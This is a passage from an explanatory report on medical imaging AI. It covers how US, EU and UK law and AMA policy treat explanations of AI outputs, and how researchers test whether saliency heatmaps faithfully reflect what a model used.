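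A pneumothorax alert would probably also fail because it supports an urgent decision. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice independently, even if the software explains it. It cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. In an emergency, a clinician is more likely to follow bad advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared.

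The 2026 revision relaxed some positions. The FDA will now generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This can benefit software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings, but not software that produces the findings from the image. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

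### What makers of imaging devices tell the FDA and users

Because imaging AI remains a device, its maker must show the FDA that it is safe and effective. One FDA regulation covers radiological triage software, which sorts a radiologist's worklist as CXRDetectAI does. The maker must give the agency a detailed description of the algorithm, including its inputs, outputs, main components and limitations, and the results of performance testing. The labelling must state which patients the device is for, what its inputs and outputs are, and how it performed. The regulation does not require the software to show why it marked a particular X-ray "critical".

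In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including patients and clinicians. That information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached an output. They define explainability as the degree to which someone can put that logic in terms a person can understand.

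Because of the qualification "when available", makers of opaque networks can still follow the principles by describing what the network is for, how they developed it and how well it works. The principles have no legal force of their own, and neither does a framework that FDA researchers have proposed for evaluating explanations.

### European duties towards hospitals and their staff

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. AI that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Most software that reads diagnostic images needs this assessment, so imaging AI is normally high-risk under Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses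 of AI, such as hiring, border control and credit scoring.

Article 13 sets out what the maker must tell the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. Like the phrase in the joint principles, this wording allows systems that have no such capacity.

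How much room Article 13 leaves is debatable. A manufacturer could argue that good instructions are all a radiologist needs to interpret a box and a score. That is plausible for a suspected pneumothorax but less convincing for a five-year cancer risk, which the radiologist cannot check by looking at the image. Article 13 does not mention this difference, so regulators and courts would have to read it into the word "appropriately".

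Article 14 requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing its use can understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to interpret outputs correctly and to disregard or override them. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require any. Because staff must be able to reject a particular alert for a particular patient, this duty covers individual outputs, which written instructions do not. An explanation is one way to fulfil it, but a second scan or enough time to read the whole image might help a radiologist more.

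These duties do not yet apply to imaging devices. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, under which the duties for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028. It also provides a mechanism to reduce overlap with medical device law, so makers may be able to meet some requirements through assessments they already undergo. Meanwhile, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence, and instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

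### Do EU patients gain a right to an explanation?

People often say that the AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation when AI contributes to decisions about their care. The wording of Article 86, which the European Commission's information service for the Act publishes in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, is much narrower. A person has the right only if:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, leaving aside critical infrastructure;
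- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already provides the same right.

The first condition excludes most imaging AI, which is high-risk through Annex I. If a screening tool misses a woman's breast cancer and the clinic sends her home, Article 86 would not normally entitle her to an explanation, even though the consequences for her could be very significant. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but again only for systems in Annex III.

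Annex III does cover some health care systems, including those that assess eligibility for public health services, price health insurance, classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The Copenhagen software that detects cardiac arrests in emergency calls would probably fall under it. An X-ray tool in an emergency department is harder to classify. It sorts images for a radiologist rather than patients for treatment, but a patient whose image stays at the back of the queue may wait longer for a chest drain. If a court regarded that as emergency triage, Article 86 could apply to a tool that is also a medical device.

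Even then, the patient would not necessarily learn what drove the score. The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital that had missed a pneumothorax might say that the software raised no alert, that a radiologist looked at the image two hours later and agreed, and that the doctor discharged the patient based on both. That explanation could well satisfy the wording of the article. It would also answer one of the questions on Ploug and Holm's list that a heatmap does not, which is why the doctor followed the AI's advice.

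### Decisions without a doctor

Data protection law offers another route to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decision-making, reads the last condition of Article 86 as giving precedence to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 lets people subject to such decisions obtain meaningful information about the logic involved.

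The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed an answer would reveal trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

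The "actually applied" standard is stricter than anything in Article 86. A plausible heatmap that did not match what the model used would presumably fail it. The Court's suggestion about different data is a form of counterfactual explanation, which suits credit scores well because a customer can understand that a higher income would have changed the result. An equivalent explanation for an X-ray would need an altered image, which the patient would probably need a radiologist to interpret.

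The right has little effect on imaging at present, because a radiologist or another doctor usually makes the decision. It would matter if a hospital let software report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist seeing them. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws heavily on it. By analogy, a clinic whose doctors approve every AI result without looking might not be able to rely on their signatures to show that a doctor made the decision. The analogy may not hold for a radiologist who reads the image properly and treats the score as one piece of evidence.

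### Plans in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates imaging AI under medical device law. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to advise on reform, and the Commission published 44 recommendations a year later. The government accepted all of them on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Acceptance did not by itself change the law (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026), but one of the response's ten priorities for the following year is stronger transparency and public confidence.

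Under the plans described in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), patients would learn when AI plays a part in their care, in a way proportionate to the use, and anyone could search for safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents. For clinicians, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an article from the health technology news site HTN, mentions recommendations on user-centred design and on transparency for device users. According to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), makers may have to supply model cards, which summarise what a model is for and how well it works, and "dynamic" labelling, which is updated as the model changes.

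Apart from the notice that AI was involved, these proposals concern the device rather than individual results. They would not explain why one X-ray scored highly, but they could reveal that a tool's performance had dropped since its last update. A heatmap of one image cannot show such a drop, which matters to every patient whose X-ray the tool reads. Detecting these drops fits the Commission's main proposal to monitor devices for as long as they are in use instead of relying on a single approval.

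It also fits the views of 78 members of the public who attended workshops that the Health Foundation held for the Commission in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. They ranked accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The group was small, and its members may still want reasons even though they ranked accuracy first.

Mills & Reeve also report the Commission's concern about "liability sinks", where clinicians and hospitals take the blame for errors that the AI and the wider system contributed to. Explanations could make this worse if a hospital treated a heatmap as proof that the radiologist could have spotted the mistake. The Commission made no specific recommendation on liability and referred to work under way elsewhere.

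The MHRA is still working out its position on explanations of individual outputs. It ran a workshop on what explainability means to different groups and how far explanations should go, as part of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing AI devices under supervision. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* proposes updating the agency's guidance so that AI devices offer "the right level" of transparency and explainability. The agency has promised a full plan in spring 2027 for carrying out the Commission's recommendations.

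### The American Medical Association's policy

Medical bodies can ask for more than the law does. The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, did so at its annual meeting in June 2025. Robeznieks (2025), in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, reports four provisions:

- Clinical AI tools should normally be explainable and come with safety and efficacy data. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and they need at least those data before anyone adopts or approves them.
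- A tool counts as explainable only if a qualified human can interpret, and act on, its explanation of how it arrived at its output. Independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, should judge this, and a developer's own declaration does not count.
- Explainability is no substitute for other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.
- Intellectual property deserves some protection, but it does not outweigh the need for explainability or cancel a patient's right to transparency and autonomy.

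The reasoning behind the policy comes from a report by the association's science council. According to the AMA's announcement, an algorithm that cannot be explained removes the clinician's training and expertise from the decision, and clinicians may feel compelled to act on information without knowing its source or being able to assess its accuracy. This concern applies more to the Copenhagen dispatchers than to a radiologist, who can still read the X-ray.

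The policy takes a sensible middle position in the philosophical dispute. It makes explanation the norm, as Amann and colleagues wanted in 2020, but does not allow it to replace trials, which Babic and colleagues feared regulators might allow. An unexplained tool can qualify as an exception, but the policy does not specify what would justify one. Good trial results alone presumably would not, since explainable tools also need safety and efficacy data.

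An explanation could be "interpretable and actionable", as the definition requires, without being faithful to the model. A radiologist could interpret a plausible but unfaithful heatmap and order a CT scan because of it. The phrase "how it arrived at its output" does imply faithfulness, so an independent judge would need to test the explanation against the model rather than only show it to doctors. The policy doesn't describe such a test, and FDA clearance wouldn't settle the question either, since it concerns safety and effectiveness. The delegates did tell the AMA to help define key terms, and the council concedes in its report that explainability is itself "hard to explain".

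In their white paper, Italian radiologists considered explanations necessary mainly for predictions and treatment advice. A joint statement by five radiology societies focuses on how to develop, buy, introduce and monitor AI tools.

*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the AMA's June 2026 additions to its policy. Under the new policy, physicians using decision-support tools should have enough information to make sound decisions, which may include the data sources and a grading of the medical evidence, depending on the tool. The AMA will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and validating that evidence. Grading suits a program that recommends a drug based on published studies, but it fits a pneumothorax detector poorly because the score for one X-ray isn't based on a set of studies.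 The relevant evidence for the detector is its own test record.

The delegates were more specific about insurers. When a health plan uses AI in refusing or reducing cover, the AMA wants the law to entitle the physician and the patient to the tool's specific clinical logic, sources and version history. It also wants audits at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines. Under such a law, a patient whose insurer used AI in refusing to pay for a CT scan would be entitled to more detail than current law gives a patient whose scan was misread by AI.

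The AMA will press for laws on AI tools that work autonomously or semi-autonomously, including in diagnosis. The laws would require transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, and would allow the tools to be used only at the treating physician's direction. The AMA's list of requirements does not mention explanations separately, but the tools would also have to comply with its general policy on AI in health care.

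## Do explanations show what the model actually used?

The AMA counts a tool as explainable only if it comes with an explanation of how it arrived at its output. Nobody can tell whether a heatmap provides such an explanation just by looking at it. The map depends on the method used to compute it, and every method discards some information. Researchers have tested heatmaps against the networks they are supposed to explain, but how well a method does often depends on the test.

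### How software computes a heatmap

The simplest saliency map is a *gradient map*. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the network's score for a finding, such as pneumothorax, would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. The value for pixel xᵢ is ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the score. One backward pass through the network gives the values for all the pixels, and the largest appear brightest on the map.

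A gradient measures only how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. If the edge of a collapsed lung has already raised the score nearly to its maximum, making the edge slightly fainter barely changes the score, so the edge can look unimportant even though it produced the alert. The integrated gradients method reduces this problem by adding up the gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank image to the real X-ray. Many gradient maps also show only the size of each value, so they don't show whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score.

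*Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works with larger patterns instead of pixels. They designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The last convolutional layer produces a set of *feature maps*, coarse grids that each record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines them in five steps:

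1. Pass the X-ray through the network, and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, along with the score y for the finding.
2. Calculate the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get that map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative values with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).
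5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

For example, a network might have just two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has the value 4 in its top left cell. The other responds to normal lung markings and has the value 2 in its bottom right cell. All the other cells are zero. The network averages each map, which gives 1 and 0.5, and computes its score as 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The gradient is 0.5 in every cell of the first map and −0.25 in every cell of the second, so these are the weights. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right. After step 4, only the top left is bright.

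The normal lung markings lowered the score, but the heatmap doesn't show them. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but the evidence against a pneumothorax is often healthy lung in the same area, which a radiologist might want to see.

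Averaging the gradients in step 3 loses information about where in a feature map the score was most sensitive. This makes no difference in the example, where the gradient is the same in every cell, but it does in networks that process the feature maps further before producing a score. Stretching the map in step 5 hides how coarse the grid is. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used DenseNet-121, a common network that turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into feature maps of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the map can't distinguish a lung edge from a chest drain in the same square.

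In the example, the values add up to the score, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, before step 4 removes the negative one. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the values always add up to the score, apart from a constant, in networks that average their feature maps and then add up the weighted averages. DenseNet-121 is such a network, so its heatmap rearranges the score and is not separate evidence about it. The rearrangement is exact for the last step, but it doesn't show how more than a hundred earlier layers turned pixels into feature maps.

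Vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches, often lack this averaging step. Chapagai and colleagues trained one, and its Grad-CAM maps spread importance almost evenly over the whole image. Readers can therefore tell little about how faithful the maps are from a product description that mentions Grad-CAM, unless it also names the type of network.

### Scrambling the network

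In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map stays the same throughout, it cannot depend on anything the network learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop maps hardly did. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training.

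They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. They argue that a map explains nothing about how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis if the map stays the same when the network is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

The experiments also showed that judging an explanation by eye can easily mislead. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the image itself, so the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, even though the pattern of positive and negative values had already disappeared.

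In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays. They tested eight methods on two public datasets, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Five of the eight failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Guided Backprop passed on both, although it had failed the 2018 test. Adebayo was an author of both papers.

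*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests why the results conflict. It showed that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided Backprop passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. The two earlier studies also used different similarity measures and pass marks. A developer who cites a pass on animal photographs has therefore given little evidence about how the method would perform on mammograms.

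Even on the right images, passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a map shows what the model used. For a network like DenseNet-121, the weights in step 4 of Grad-CAM come directly from the final layer, so randomising that layer is almost certain to change the map. When Chapagai and colleagues did this, the correlation between old and new maps fell to 0.03. But when they compared Grad-CAM with two other methods, LIME and SHAP, the three did not all agree on how strongly the evidence was concentrated in the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated fairly well, at 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME's correlations with them were as low as 0.06. LIME covers parts of the image at random and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, so it may be measuring something slightly different. A radiologist who sees only one of these maps cannot tell that another would look different.

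### Deleting what the map marks

A deletion test checks more directly whether the network used the areas a heatmap highlights. The software erases the area the map marks as most important, then the next most important, and so on, and measures the network's performance after each step. If the map is faithful, performance should fall faster than when the software erases areas at random.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, did this for 16 explanation methods applied to a network that graded brain tumours. For each patient, the network received four types of MRI scan, which show different properties of the same tissue. It graded about 88% of cases correctly. The researchers measured each method's advantage over random deletion on a scale from −1 to 1. LIME scored highest at 0.37, while Grad-CAM scored 0.16 and plain gradients scored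 0.05.

They also built a test in which they knew what a correct heatmap should show. They generated artificial tumours whose shape always matched the tumour's grade on one type of scan, called T1C, but only 70% of the time on another, called FLAIR. When the shapes on the two scans indicated different grades, the trained network followed T1C in 99% of cases. A faithful heatmap should therefore have marked the tumour on the T1C scan. The researchers scored each heatmap by the share of its colour that fell there, and none of the 16 methods averaged 0.5. Guided Backprop scored highest, at 0.49, and Grad-CAM lowest, at 0.02. LIME, which had done best on the deletion test, scored 0.05.

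The artificial scans used a different network, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, two reasonable tests of faithfulness would have led someone choosing a heatmap method for an MRI product to opposite conclusions about LIME. Doctors' opinions would not have settled the question, because six neurosurgeons in training rated the heatmaps and their agreement was close to chance.

Deletion can also mislead, because the edited image may look like nothing in the training data. Suppose the software blacks out the top of the lung. Air is dark on an X-ray, so the black patch could resemble a large pneumothorax, and the score might rise even if the heatmap was right. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the network on the edited images, but then they are testing a different network from the one that produced the alert.

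### Repeating the explanation

A third approach is to check whether the map stays the same when nothing important has changed. Adebayo and colleagues cite two other groups that deliberately manipulated saliency maps, which supports the warning from Babic and colleagues that changing a few pixels can alter an explanation. If two X-rays look identical and get the same score but have different heatmaps, a clinician can hardly rely on either map. Yet both maps could be faithful, because a network's score can respond unevenly to tiny changes and a gradient map will reproduce that unevenness.

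Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice and compared the two sets of maps on a scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the most repeatable method was XRAI, which scores whole regions, at 0.64, and the least repeatable was SmoothGrad, at 0.18. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image to make the result steadier, but its maps still differed greatly between the two trained networks. Networks trained to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.98, probably in part because most of an outline image is blank.

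Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so low repeatability does not prove that the maps are unfaithful. It does mean that the heatmaps radiologists are used to may change after a software update, even if the device's accuracy doesn't.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The best-known studies of medical heatmaps measured whether the maps mark the same place a radiologist would, not whether they show what the model used. Arun and colleagues scored the overlap between maps and outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, and a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.40. As a baseline, the researchers averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into a single map and used it for every patient, regardless of the X-ray. This map scored 0.14. Of the eight methods, only XRAI did significantly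 better, but it failed the scrambling test on both datasets.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own and marked the most representative point. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the radiologists' point did, and its overlap with the outline was about a quarter lower than theirs. It did worst on lung lesions, and its results were poorest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For tubes and other devices, the network's AUC was 0.97, but the brightest point was on the device only 36% of the time.

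In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines to test newly trained networks. The brightest point was inside the outline for 58% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38% with the transformer, compared with 89% for the radiologists, so newer networks have evidently not solved the problem. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, which compares each box with copies of the same size in other positions. Only the part of a method's score above what the displaced copies get is evidence that it found the disease. The paper applies the same test to radiologists' own boxes.

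All these figures measure plausibility. If a network detects pneumothorax by the chest drain, a faithful heatmap should highlight the drain, not the pneumothorax, and would score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the heatmap method was at fault. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) add in *Unifying VXAI* that a map may look right when the network and the method are both wrong. The comparisons do show that heatmaps locate disease poorly, and Arun and colleagues reasonably recommend networks trained for that task instead.

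Developers have often skipped even these comparisons. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 computer science papers that introduced a method of explanation, and one in three supported it only with selected examples that looked convincing. Many tests exist. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on them and sorted the tests into 41 groups. But researchers have not agreed on which to use, so a developer can pick one that its method passes.

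### When a good model needs an irrelevant measurement

*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly faithful heatmap can mislead, using examples simple enough to work out by hand. In an equivalent version of one example, there are two measurements: the disease signal plus noise, and the same noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first.

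| | First measurement | Second measurement | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with the disease | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient without the disease | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 | 0 |

The first measurement alone is misleading here because it is higher in the healthy patient. The second does not indicate who is ill, but the model needs it to rank the patients correctly. Statisticians call it a *suppressor variable*. The gradient of the output is 1 for the first measurement and −1 for the second, so a gradient map that shows only size marks both equally. Deletion supports the map, since replacing the second measurement with zero changes the outputs to 4 and 5 and puts the patients in the wrong order.

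Something similar could happen with the brain scans. T1C is a scan taken after an injection of contrast agent, and radiologists compare it with a scan taken before the injection, because some tissue is bright even without the agent. Suppose that brightness before the injection is unrelated to a tumour's grade. A good network would still subtract it, and a faithful heatmap would mark the earlier scan. Radiologists would probably understand why, since they make the same comparison themselves. They would be less likely to understand a heatmap that marked a patch of shoulder on an X-ray because the network used it to correct for exposure. The marked shoulder would look just like a shortcut, although the correction makes the network more accurate.

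In real data, the noise in two measurements is usually related but not identical. Haufe and colleagues also give the formula for this case. If the noise in the two measurements has correlation c and spreads s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives the second measurement −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice the spread in the first measurement, the factor is −1.6, so the second measurement, which carries no information about the disease, gets the larger weight in magnitude.

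The problem affects gradient maps, integrated gradients, LIME, common versions of SHAP and counterfactual explanations. It also affects simple linear models, whose weights anyone can read, so using interpretable models, as Rudin prefers, doesn't remove it. Some methods correctly ignore suppressors in these examples by accounting for how the measurements are related in the data. According to Haufe and colleagues, these methods either can't handle more complex models or have done poorly in tests on them.

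Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define what an explanation is supposed to establish before they design a method. That seems right, because the parts of an image that the output depended on may not be the parts that contain evidence of disease. The output depended on the second measurement, for example, even though that measurement contains no evidence of disease. A radiologist looking at a heatmap is likely to assume that it shows both.

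### Is a faithful explanation possible?

Some researchers have given up on explaining black boxes to their users. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper whose many authors include Ghassemi and Haufe, treat a post hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. Rudin argued that a completely faithful imitation would make the black box unnecessary. Afroogh and colleagues extend her argument by adding that any other imitation is unfaithful, or at least nobody knows how faithful it is. They would rather have qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

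The argument applies well to LIME, which fits a second model. It applies less well to Grad-CAM on a network like DenseNet-121, where the map exactly describes one step of the network's computation and so is incomplete rather than false.

### Named concepts and similar cases

A *concept bottleneck model* builds the explanation into the prediction. One part of the network scores named clinical features, and another part makes the diagnosis from those scores. For a chest X-ray, the features might be a visible lung edge and no lung markings beyond it. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes, which a heatmap does not allow. But experts have to label these features in the training images.

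The explanation is faithful only if the diagnosis depends only on the named concepts. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wang, Hou and Chen, 2024) describes a model that also uses unnamed concepts, which it learns during training, because models limited to named concepts tend to be less accurate than black boxes. The model can show where in an image an unnamed concept is active, but a doctor still has to guess what it means. If one of these responded to chest drains, the list of named concepts would not reveal it and would still look sensible.

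Information can also leak through the named concepts themselves. Their scores are usually decimals, and a network trained on concepts and diagnosis together can use small differences in a score to encode other information. For example, a lung-edge score of 0.93 instead of 0.91 might indicate that there is a drain. Developers can check for this by rounding the scores to yes or no and measuring how much accuracy the model loses, although some of the loss may come from discarding real degrees of certainty.

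Even without leakage, the concept scores come from a deep network, and they don't show how it produced them. It could score a lung edge as present because it detected a drain. The scores may also be wrong. On a set of skin lesion images, Wang and colleagues' model made the right diagnosis 88% of the time but identified the concepts correctly only 81% of the time. A doctor would therefore sometimes see a correct diagnosis with incorrect reasons.

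*Prototype models* compare parts of an image with stored examples and base the output on the similarities. Barnett and colleagues published one for breast masses in 2021. The comparison is part of the calculation, but the network measures similarity using its own internal features. It may match two masses on brightness when a radiologist sees that they share a ragged border. To find out which feature the network used, someone has to alter the border and the brightness separately and see which one changes the similarity score.

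### Images altered to change the answer

An altered image can show what affected the classifier's answer, as well as where it is in the image. Usually a second network, called a generator, redraws the X-ray until the classifier gives the opposite answer. If only the lung edge has moved, its original position seems to have caused the alert.

Changes too small to see are often enough to flip a classifier's answer, but they would explain nothing to a radiologist, so developers train the generator to produce realistic X-rays. The generator learns what is realistic from its own training images, where pneumothorax and chest drains often occur together. When it removes the pneumothorax, it may remove the drain as well. The radiologist then sees two changes and cannot tell whether the classifier responded to one or both, or whether the generator made one only because the two features often occur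 together. Making the changes one at a time and recording the score after each would help to separate their effects.

Suppressors also cause problems for counterfactual methods. In the example with two measurements, changing only the second changes the output, so a counterfactual method may produce an image with that change. In a real patient, the same noise affects both measurements and the second cannot change without the first, so the altered image would show a patient who could not exist.

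### Explanations as hypotheses

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a heatmap as a measurement, like an instrument reading, rather than as an explanation. It defines an explanation as a statement in ordinary language that predicts the model's output, so that anyone can look for cases where the prediction fails.

Schirris and colleagues tested the explanation given for a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images of tissue. Its developers' earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. Schirris and colleagues built a viewer that recalculates the score as the user moves a small window across the slide. When the window included fat cells mixed with tumour, the score rose as predicted, and did so very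 consistently. The score also rose when the window included healthy glands, which contradicted the explanation. Immune cells raised the score in one place but often coincided with low scores elsewhere.

A heatmap alone would not have exposed the mistake about glands. Grad-CAM highlighted them, but a pathologist who believed the original explanation could have assumed they were lowering the risk. The window test is still a rough experiment, because moving the window to include a gland also pushes other tissue out of it.

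To compare whole explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, describe 132 image patches and predict from each explanation whether the risk model would score them high or low. The detailed explanation and a one-line version (tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it) both achieved an AUC of 0.62. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels achieved 0.55, which is close to chance. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed and one-line versions reached 0.79 and 0.77. The test separated sensible explanations from a nonsensical one but gave no reason to prefer the detailed version. The patches were few and hand-picked, and some of the errors may have been GPT-4o's.

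An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well for the wrong reason. Suppose a model detects chest drains, and most of the patients with a pneumothorax have drains. The explanation "the model gives high scores to X-rays with a pneumothorax" would then predict its scores accurately. It would fail on patients who have one without the other, and Kina and Petersen used such patients to expose the shortcut in their model. Testing an explanation properly therefore means searching for cases where it and rival explanations predict different scores. The result describes the model's behaviour across many patients, but a radiologist judging a single alert would still need to know whether the drain mattered for that patient. To check this, software could erase the drain from the X-ray and recalculate the score, provided that the editing changed nothing else.

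## Does a plausible explanation mean the output is correct?

Even if a heatmap faithfully shows what the network used, a radiologist looking at an alert mainly wants to know whether the patient has a pneumothorax. A sensible-looking explanation is a natural reason to trust the alert more, but how much more depends on how often wrong alerts also come with one.

### Plausibility as a diagnostic test

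Judging whether an explanation is plausible works like a diagnostic test for software errors. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts and 800 are correct. If the explanation looks plausible for 90% of the correct alerts and 70% of the wrong ones, 720 correct and 140 wrong alerts have plausible explanations. Of these 860 alerts, 84% are correct, only slightly more than the 80% for all alerts. The table compares this example with two others, which also use illustrative numbers.

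| Plausible among correct alerts | Plausible among wrong alerts | Chance of a correct alert if the explanation is plausible | Chance if it is implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 720/860 = 84% | 80/140 = 57% |
| 90% | 20% | 720/760 = 95% | 80/240 = 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 800/1,000 = 80% | Never happens |

Bayes' rule gives the same results in one step. The odds that an alert is correct start at 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. A plausible explanation multiplies these odds by the share of correct alerts with plausible explanations divided by the share of wrong alerts with plausible explanations. This ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3, in the first row and 90/20, or 4.5, in the second.

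In the last row the ratio is 1, so the check doesn't help the radiologist judge whether the output is correct. A developer can cause this without meaning to deceive anyone, by tuning the explanations until they all look plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. Its sentences may sound right regardless of what the classifier did.

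The chance that an alert with a plausible explanation is correct also depends on how often alerts are correct overall. In the earlier example, where 2% of patients had a pneumothorax, 38% of alerts were correct. With the rates in the first row, a plausible explanation would raise that to 44%, so the alert would still probably be wrong. If the software misses a pneumothorax, it produces no alert, so there may be no explanation to judge.

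### Right region, wrong reading

An explanation can be plausible or implausible whether the output is right or wrong:

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation plausible | The heatmap marks the top of the lung, and CT confirms a pneumothorax there. | The heatmap marks a brain tumour, but the software grades an aggressive tumour as a less aggressive one. |
| Explanation implausible | The heatmap marks a chest drain, and the patient does have a pneumothorax. | The heatmap marks the "L" or "R" on the film, and the software reports COVID-19 in a patient who does not have it. |

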